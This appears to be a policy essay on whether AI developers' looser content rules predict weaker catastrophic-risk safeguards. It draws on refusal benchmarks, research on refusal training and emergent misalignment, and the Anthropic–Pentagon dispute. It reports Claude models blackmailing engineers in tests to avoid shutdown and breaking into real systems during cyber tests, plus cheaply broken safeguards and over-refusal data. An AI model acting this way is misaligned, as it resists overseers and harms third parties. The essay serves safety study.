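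Google DeepMind's results are harder to attribute to money or law, since it has ample funds and operates under much the same laws as OpenAI. Google DeepMind refused nearly as much harmful content as Anthropic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost all the virology questions, and its safeguards cost under $300 to break. Someone who judged those safeguards by its content refusals would have trusted them too much, which is the more dangerous of the two mistakes the common-cause hypothesis can lead to.

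Differences in resources can also create a misleading correlation between content rules and safeguards against catastrophic capabilities. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. A small developer may lack the staff to build good filters of any kind, so it will have both a permissive chatbot and poor protection against weapons requests. Mistral, which came last or joint last in every column, may be an example. If so, its content refusals help to predict its other safeguards because both depend on its budget. That correlation is no reason to expect weaker safeguards when a large company relaxes a rule on erotica, since the change does not reduce the company's budget.

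Developers also release their models in different ways, so few are comparable. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the files of their leading models without protection against people removing the safeguards, so their refusal scores describe only the unmodified models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tests biological safeguards, found the strongest ones in a handful of highly capable models whose files are not public. It notes that these safeguards offer little practical security if equally capable but permissive open models are freely available.

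### Dangerous help and needless refusals

A better test would score the same models on how often they help with dangerous requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, does this with 500 expert-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request to update a famous 1950 robbery so that the thieves defeat modern security, and the harmless one is a request for an account of the original crime.

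For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains usable help. Three AI models judge the answer, and the risk score is the average share of questions that get a majority "yes". The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the tested model declines, and lower is better on both scores.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which also uses private prompts, gives both scores for 26 models. The table includes one model from each of seven developers. Rank 1 is the lowest score in each column.

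| Model | Risk score | Risk rank | Over-refusal score | Over-refusal rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.0 | 1 | 7.4 | 7 | 36 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 27.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 40.1 | 3 | 5.0 | 6 | 9 |
| Mistral Mixtral 8x22B | 56.1 | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.4 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 61.7 | 6 | 1.6 | 3 | 9 |
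| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 36 |

The squared rank differences add up to 104, so the rank correlation is 1 - (6 × 104) / (7 × 48), or -0.86. For all 26 models it is -0.78. Models that refuse fewer harmless requests tend to give more dangerous help.

This supports the common-cause hypothesis less strongly than it may seem to, because FORTRESS does not measure the kind of content rules that developers relaxed. Its harmless prompts are about weapons, terrorism and crime, and it contains nothing on adult fiction, political opinion or tone. It also leaves out offensive cyber operations. Both scores largely depend on how cautious a model is near the same dangerous subjects, so a developer that makes its model less cautious there will reduce one score and raise the other. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a newer benchmark with 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, uses the same paired design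 and has the same limitation.

Even on topics close to weapons, the trade-off between lowering risk and answering harmless prompts is not fixed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 and refused 21.1 percent of harmless prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 4.5 percent, but its risk score was 38.0, which is what a weaker filter would produce. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning improved on both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, refusing 1.9 percent with a risk score of 24.8. SecureBio likewise found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless biology requests.

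The gaps between developers have since shrunk. On the current leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2, Claude Fable 5.2 15.6, Muse Spark 20.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 21.3. Google's best score was above 50 in 2025, which suggests that its earlier models did not reflect a lasting disposition. Scale AI lists no over-refusal scores for these newer models, so nobody can use the leaderboard to repeat the correlation. If it did add them, a company that relies on classifiers would seem to over-refuse less than it does, because Scale AI does not count a refusal when a developer's filter blocks a harmless prompt before the model can answer.

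### What the safety indices grade

Independent indices seem to make developers easier to compare, since they reduce much evidence to one grade. For the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

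The overall score is unsuitable for testing the common-cause hypothesis because it already includes content, so comparing it with content permissiveness would partly compare content with itself. One of the score's six areas, current harms, uses AIR-Bench, and the reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in that area partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

The grades for individual categories are more useful. xAI received an F for current harms but came fifth of nine for both risk assessment and safety frameworks, ahead of all three Chinese developers and Mistral. It still did poorly in both areas. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

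The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and received survey answers from only five of the nine companies. A secretive developer with good safeguards would therefore get a worse grade than it deserved. Stelling and colleagues score only written safety frameworks, which keeps chatbot content out of the comparison. Their scores also give little support to the idea that the developers with risqué chatbots are the weakest. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent. Cohere, which mainly sells AI to businesses, scored lowest, with 8 percent, half of xAI's score.

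The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A ranking would not show a change that all four made.

### Differences between companies and changes within them

A ranking of developers cannot show what happens to one company's safeguards after it relaxes its content rules, because many of the differences between companies are stable. If one developer has a larger safety team than another, or is regulated by a stricter government, that difference will remain after it changes a rule on erotica.

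Seven developers have AIR-Bench scores from both November 2025 and May 2026, which allows a rough check of changes within companies. Each cell shows the percentage of requests refused on the earlier and later dates.

| Developer | Harmful content | Cyber and operational misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 62 → 92 | 29 → 94 |
| DeepSeek | 54 → 80 | 28 → 70 |
| xAI | 51 → 70 | 30 → 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 73 → 83 | 64 → 81 |
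| OpenAI | 83 → 87 | 98 → 89 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 81 → 82 | 61 → 78 |
| Anthropic | 88 → 85 | 81 → 75 |

Ranking the developers by how much each score changed gives a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the two kinds of refusal change together within a company, and it deserves some weight. But nearly all the changes were towards more refusals. The three developers with the largest increases also started with the lowest scores on both measures, so they had the most room to improve. They may have caught up by adopting standard refusal training, which would raise both scores. The correlation therefore does not show that a developer with mature safeguards will weaken them when it relaxes a content rule.

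Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers at the centre of the dispute, changed less on content than any other developer except Alibaba, and their results conflict. Anthropic refused slightly fewer harmful-content and cyber requests, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts. OpenAI refused more harmful-content requests but fewer cyber requests, so its content score would have wrongly suggested that it had tightened its cyber safeguards. Differences of a few points may also come from comparing models of different sizes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. SecureBio found that even a single model's score on its biology test could change from one day to the next, apparently because developers were adjusting their safeguards between tests.

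## Testing whether relaxed refusals weaken other refusals inside a model

Training a model to refuse less in one area might also make it refuse less in another. A company that relaxes its rule on erotica could then unintentionally release a model that gives more help with pathogens. In that case, loosened content rules would predict weaker catastrophic-risk safeguards even if the separate-treatment hypothesis is right about the company's intentions.

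### How refusal training can spread

OpenAI has a separate written policy for each category of sensitive request, such as erotic content, privacy and illicit wrongdoing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the company trains its reasoning models to follow these policies. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy. OpenAI discards the unsafe answers and trains the model on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply it from memory. Then, during reinforcement learning, other models score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

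The policies are separate, but they all shape the same model. Developers rely on training to carry over to new requests, because they cannot write an example of every dangerous one. A model that has learned to refuse many questions about explosives should also refuse a new one. This effect may not stop at the edge of a category. Training a model to write sex scenes may affect only sex scenes, or it may make the model less likely to refuse in general.

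### One mechanism or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern of activity inside a model could raise or lower how often it refused many kinds of harmful request. If every refusal depends on that pattern, training that weakens it to allow erotica could also weaken refusals of requests about weapons.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied three small open models using 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, and questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own pattern of activity inside the model. Most pairs of patterns scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet strengthening any of the patterns had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything,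 including harmless requests. The choice of pattern mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

The patterns for content policy and safety resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for vague or impossible requests. When the researchers suppressed the main safety pattern, refusals about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics also collapsed, while some refusals of vague or impossible requests survived. This makes it plausible that changes to content rules could accidentally affect safeguards, or the reverse. But intervening directly in a model's activity is imprecise, and Joad and colleagues conclude that it flattens real differences between types of refusal. Ordinary training might preserve those differences.

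Other research has separated refusal into parts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found partly distinct patterns for refusing from lack of knowledge and refusing because of danger, and each led models to give different reasons. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) identified separate features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for detecting harm and for refusing. If other models work similarly, the risk to other refusals depends on how a developer relaxes a rule. Teaching a model that erotica is not harmful could leave its refusals of harmful requests intact. Making it less likely to refuse when it detects harm would be riskier.

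Refusal also depends on the persona a model adopts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that a compliant persona strongly suppressed refusals. In one Llama model, cancelling the persona's influence restored the refusal rate to 96.8 percent, from an original 97.4 percent. A change of tone could therefore affect safeguards if it also changes the model's persona.

### Removing refusals in one area

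Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether losing refusals in one area weakens them in others, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two small open models to stop refusing in one area, either cybersecurity or what they called safety, a mixture of harmful requests from public test sets. They then measured refusals in seven areas.

| Model | Area relaxed | Refusals in that area | Refusals in the other area |
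|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 94% → 37% | Cybersecurity: 67% → 10% |
| Qwen 7B | Safety | 98% → 18% | Cybersecurity: 93% → 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 67% → 6% | Safety: 94% → 64% |
| Qwen 7B | Cybersecurity | 93% → 10% | Safety: 98% → 91% |

After training on the safety requests, both models refused an even smaller share of cyber requests, which the training had not targeted. Training on cyber requests had a much weaker effect on safety refusals, especially in Qwen. Mushtaq and colleagues found a possible explanation in Mistral. Before any of this training, its representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other areas, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety.

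Erotica is a narrow category, so the cybersecurity rows are probably the better guide to the effects of relaxing a rule on it, although those rows still include a 30-point loss.

The researchers then repeated the safety experiment but mixed in examples of refusals from the other areas. Mistral's cyber refusals recovered fully, to 70 percent, but Qwen's reached only 55 percent. Mistral's refusals of requests involving bias, which had fallen from 97 to 40 percent, recovered only to 57 percent. A large developer trains on all its policies together and tests the result, which is closer to this second experiment. I would therefore expect weakened refusals to spread less in a commercial model than the table suggests, though the partial recoveries show that mixing in refusal examples does not always work.

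### Changes of tone and character

Most of the loosening in chatbots concerned what they may discuss and how they sound, but no experiment seems to have tested the most relevant case, which is whether training a model to write adult fiction makes it refuse fewer requests about weapons. Researchers could test this by comparing that model with a copy trained on an equal amount of ordinary fiction. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), a method for training models on chosen subsets of safety policies, treats sexual content and violence as separate policies, so some of the tools already exist.

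The best evidence on tone suggests that training a model to sound warmer doesn't weaken its refusals. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) five finished models on 3,667 pairs of messages in which they had rewritten the model's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, but they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The refusal test covered harmful requests in general, so it could have missed a change specific to biology.

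A rougher experiment suggests the opposite. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blogger fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 2,000 encyclopaedia-style answers rewritten with heavy swearing. The blogger reviewed the 75 answers that an automated grader had rated worst and judged about 10 clearly malicious. A control model trained on the original, polite answers produced none. Most of the other low-rated answers were merely rude, and the grader tended to mark down swearing even when told to ignore it. The blogger did not measure refusals about weapons. The blogger had originally planned to use sexually explicit material, but many of the candidate models didn't refuse such requests reliably enough to make the test useful.

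This result belongs to a line of research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The figure was about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

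This result is weaker evidence for accidental spread than it seems. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing complied with such requests without becoming broadly malicious. A model's refusals and its general character can therefore fail separately, so a test of one does not cover the other.

The apparent purpose of the training also mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the broad misalignment did not appear. OpenAI found that training on wrong answers in any of many narrow subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Erotica written for an adult who asked for it is more like the requested insecure code than like flaws hidden from the user, so it seems less likely to make a model broadly misaligned. However, the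 swearing in the profanity experiment was also harmless, and *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* lists an experiment in which training on aesthetic preferences alone was enough to cause misalignment.

### When Anthropic's safety training carried over

The same uncertainty affects attempts to make models safer. In tests using fictional dilemmas, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways of preventing this and measured how far the effects of each one spread.

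The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set brought it to about 1 percent. The researchers then matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which Claude advised users who faced ethical problems. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, even though the advice was much less similar to the tests.

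In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that training on personality statements, without examples of harmful requests, also improved safety.

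Nearly all the data in Anthropic's ordinary safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, and the training did not carry over well to situations in which the model could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training helped, even though the model never needed the tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character still often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

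None of these experiments relaxed a rule, so applying them to erotica requires some guesswork. They suggest that training a model on examples of permitted scenes would mostly affect similar requests, while teaching it a broad principle would affect a wider range. If a developer justified adult fiction to its model by saying that adults may decide for themselves, the model might apply the same reason to a request about toxins. This possibility is worth testing because OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec puts more weight on values and less on detailed rules. Emphasizing values could also help, since a model that understands why bioweapons are different should be harder to confuse.

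### Safe partial answers

OpenAI had already reduced refusals deliberately while trying not to increase harm. It introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before it wrote them into the Model Spec. The older method taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable, but the request's wording could easily mislead the model. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material when the request sounded technical, but refused to give them when it sounded more suspicious.

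The new method judges the answer. One model scores its safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal and a general explanation both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the explanation 0.6. Their rewards are therefore 0.1 and 0.6, and training favours the explanation. However, an answer with a minor violation can earn slightly more than the safe explanation. If it scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63.

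OpenAI relaxed the underlying policy too. Its models were previously supposed to refuse anything close to advice on wrongdoing, but the test is now whether an answer would materially help someone do harm. For example, a model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate.

The researchers built two models that differed only in training method and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

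The released models differed more. On the biology prompts, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, but it was a newer and more capable model, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the training method.

This is the best evidence that a developer can make a model refuse less without making it more dangerous. But OpenAI penalised unsafe answers in every category throughout training, so it doesn't show whether relaxed refusals would spread harmfully without that penalty. The researchers also graded each answer separately, which leaves open whether a patient user could assemble something dangerous from many acceptable answers. The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, trying to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model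 refuses.

### Safeguards outside the model

Even if relaxed content rules did weaken a model's refusals about weapons, other safeguards would remain. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers now combine training with classifiers and monitoring after release, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Retraining a chatbot to swear does not alter a separate classifier, such as the one that screens Fable 5's biology requests, or change who qualifies for trusted access. Developers can also test a classifier by itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders competing for rewards between April and September 2026.

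Layered safeguards reduce the damage if relaxing one refusal weakens others, but they don't eliminate it. For ChatGPT agent, the rough estimate was that between 2 and 3 in 100 attempts would get past both the model and its monitors. If a relaxed content rule doubled the model's own failures, nearly 5 in 100 would succeed, even with the same monitors.

A safeguard that is separate from the model is also easier to remove. A developer has to train and test a new version of a model to take out its refusals, but it can retune a classifier in weeks or switch it off with a setting. Anthropic's contractors used models without biology classifiers for eleven months because of one such setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately switched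 off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access.

Once the filters are off, the model's own refusals matter most, and they can be uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused nearly all of one set of cyber requests from approved defenders but completed most of another.

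## Identifying the pressures that act on each kind of rule

Developers can change some safeguards quickly, so it matters who wants them changed and why. The common-cause hypothesis requires at least one pressure that acts on both content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards. Several pressures do, though some push towards stricter rules.

| Source of pressure | Content rules | Catastrophic-risk safeguards |
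|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Mostly looser | Looser when ordinary work gets blocked |
| Rivals | Looser | Looser |
| Staff | Stricter, on thin evidence | Stricter, on thin evidence |
| Investors | Unclear | Unclear |
| Courts and state attorneys general | Stricter for children | Stricter since the Hugging Face break-in |
| Legislators | Stricter for children | More disclosure |
| US executive branch | Looser on politics | Stricter on public cyber risk, looser for the military |

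### Users and business customers

Complaints about blocked requests are the clearest pressure on both kinds of rule. They preceded Anthropic's easing of its political ban in 2025 and its narrower biology filter and looser cyber safeguards in 2026. By September, Axios was reporting developers' complaints about Claude's safety interventions as a business problem. It covered the reduced interventions alongside a price cut for long-running agents and concluded that Anthropic was doing a lot "to retain customers".

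However, the two kinds of rule do not always draw complaints from the same customers. OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode because other work was "a higher priority for more users", according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. A programmer who threatens to leave over blocked security work gives a company a reason to narrow its cyber filter, but not to allow erotica. Customer pressure can therefore loosen the two kinds of rule at different times.

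A company can also sometimes satisfy customers without permitting more. Data storage had been one of the complaints about Fable 5's safeguards. In the same September release, Anthropic offered businesses privacy protections that it considers equivalent to not storing their data, while keeping its ability to police misuse.

### Rivals, staff and investors

Customers can threaten to leave more credibly when they have a rival to switch to. Weeks after xAI launched its flirtatious companion, Altman admitted that OpenAI was sometimes tempted by sexualised features. The clause about competitors in OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company lower its requirements for catastrophic capabilities in response to a rival's release. Competition therefore pushes OpenAI to loosen both kinds of rule, although the company has set conditions only for loosening its catastrophic safeguards.

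Staff seem to push towards caution, but there is little evidence that they succeed. A senior executive reportedly resigned in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but the agreement survived. Adler, the best-known insider to criticise the plan for erotica, had already left the company. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but not those who object to a flirtatious chatbot.

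A stock-market listing could create pressure to either loosen or tighten rules, because investors have reason to dislike both lost customers and public scandals. Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its listing, but it did not give way. The claimed losses indicate how much investors had at stake, but not what they asked the company to do.

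### Duties under SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Legislators treat the two kinds of rule very differently. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

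- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Erotica, insults and political opinions are nowhere near this definition.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their published safety frameworks, a duty critics invoked over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to do this when it rewrites its rule on erotica.

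But the law lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it explains why. The maximum penalty is also small. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, puts it at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that size. Delaying a major model could easily cost more.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in SB 53, because it did not qualify as a reportable incident. Such incidents generally involve death, injury, harm on a catastrophic scale or a model that deceives its own developer. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach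 another organisation's security. OpenAI had already started monitoring its own models much more widely, so the amendment would make its rivals bear a similar expense. A law that binds every competitor weakens the argument that a careful company will fall behind.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also concentrates on severe risks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not adult content as such. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they are a much stronger threat than California's.

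When xAI signed the code in 2025, it accepted only the safety and security chapter and declined those on transparency and copyright. The large American developer with the most permissive chatbot therefore accepted outside duties on catastrophic risk, which fits the separate-treatment hypothesis. Of the risks in the code, harmful manipulation is the closest to a content rule. OpenAI returned to it in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the law appears to have led the company to restore some of the attention it withdrew when it stopped tracking persuasion.

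Chatbots' effects on users usually come under other laws. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that some US states have considered parallel bills for frontier models, while others have focused on uses such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment. California did both, and its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day as SB 53. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from users they know to be minors, but it does not forbid erotica for adults.

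### Lawsuits over children and over hacking

Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found OpenAI responsive after discussing with Altman a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. The same month, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

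Florida went further and sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General is asking the court to end an alleged public nuisance and to hold Altman personally liable. In the complaint, the Attorney General blames the harm to minors on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", which is close to the common-cause hypothesis.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta also sued OpenAI, but over cybersecurity. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) indicates that he is also relying on public nuisance. Two states have therefore used similar legal theories against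 the same company, one over a chatbot's effects on children and the other over safeguards on hacking.

If both states win, OpenAI will have reason to become stricter in both areas, but its rules for adults may not change. It could address much of Florida's complaint with better age checks and parental controls and still allow erotica for verified adults.

Lawsuits about misleading safety claims may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer a vague safety framework to a precise one, because a vague framework makes fewer promises that the company could break. SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework and reasons for changing it, but it leaves much of the content to the company.

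### Washington on politics and cyber risk

The Trump administration has pushed the two kinds of rule in opposite directions. In July 2025 the president signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that sells much the same model to the public has a reason to adjust both versions. Anthropic eased its political ban about three weeks later, citing users' complaints. OpenAI had opened up sensitive topics five months before the order, so the order was at most one influence among several.

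On cyber risk, by contrast, the administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic has also defended a restriction on national security grounds. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, a spokesperson says that Fable 5's limit on help with AI development stops foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. A company can keep a safeguard more easily when the government wants it for the same reason.

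Military use is different because one powerful customer demanded both fewer political restrictions and fewer limits on dangerous uses. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected AI models with ideological "tuning" and required the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

### Anthropic, OpenAI and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with special versions of Claude since March 2025. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to use them for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the dispute developed.

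In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company its concerns were "understandable", but that many other vendors had never raised them. Common Dreams reported that week that xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to one, so rivals' willingness to sign was already weakening Anthropic's position. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

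Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough. That objection might disappear as models improve, whereas he objected to mass surveillance in itself.

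The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. The argument has some force because voters can hold a government, but not Anthropic, responsible for military decisions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers later added that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect like ordinary hardware. On that view, the department has to trust its supplier. But the government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers.

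On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but declared three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It planned to enforce them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its classifiers and involving its own security-cleared staff. OpenAI said it made the deal because the military needed strong AI and because an agreement might calm the conflict between the government and AI companies. It opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the department to offer other developers the same terms.

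OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings partly support that criticism. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. But OpenAI's contract also has a weakness, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of them requires it, OpenAI must rely on its other protections. The company says an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not permit.

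OpenAI's original wording on surveillance also relied heavily on existing law. Users sided with Anthropic and pushed the Claude app to the top of the App Store, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI published details of its contract under this pressure. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The ban covers much of the gap Amodei had described. In this case users pressed for a firmer limit, which they seldom do when a filter interrupts their own work.

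The legal outcome is unsettled. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, which may choose its suppliers and had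 planned to stop using Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a developer can keep a fixed limit under severe pressure. Its main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, and it risked far more by defying Hegseth. However, the dispute concerned surveillance and weapons use, not biological or cyber safeguards. Anthropic had already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, so the case does not show that it would resist a similar demand on cyber safeguards.

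Anthropic was less firm about another commitment. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, its revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise because of rivals, but in the same week it kept two limits despite threats from its own government. The most likely explanation is that it had more to lose by pausing than by keeping those limits. A pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, while most of its customers had no use for autonomous weapons. If so, a company's firmness on a limit depends more on what it would lose by keeping that limit than on a general disposition towards strictness or permissiveness.

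### When both kinds of rule would move together

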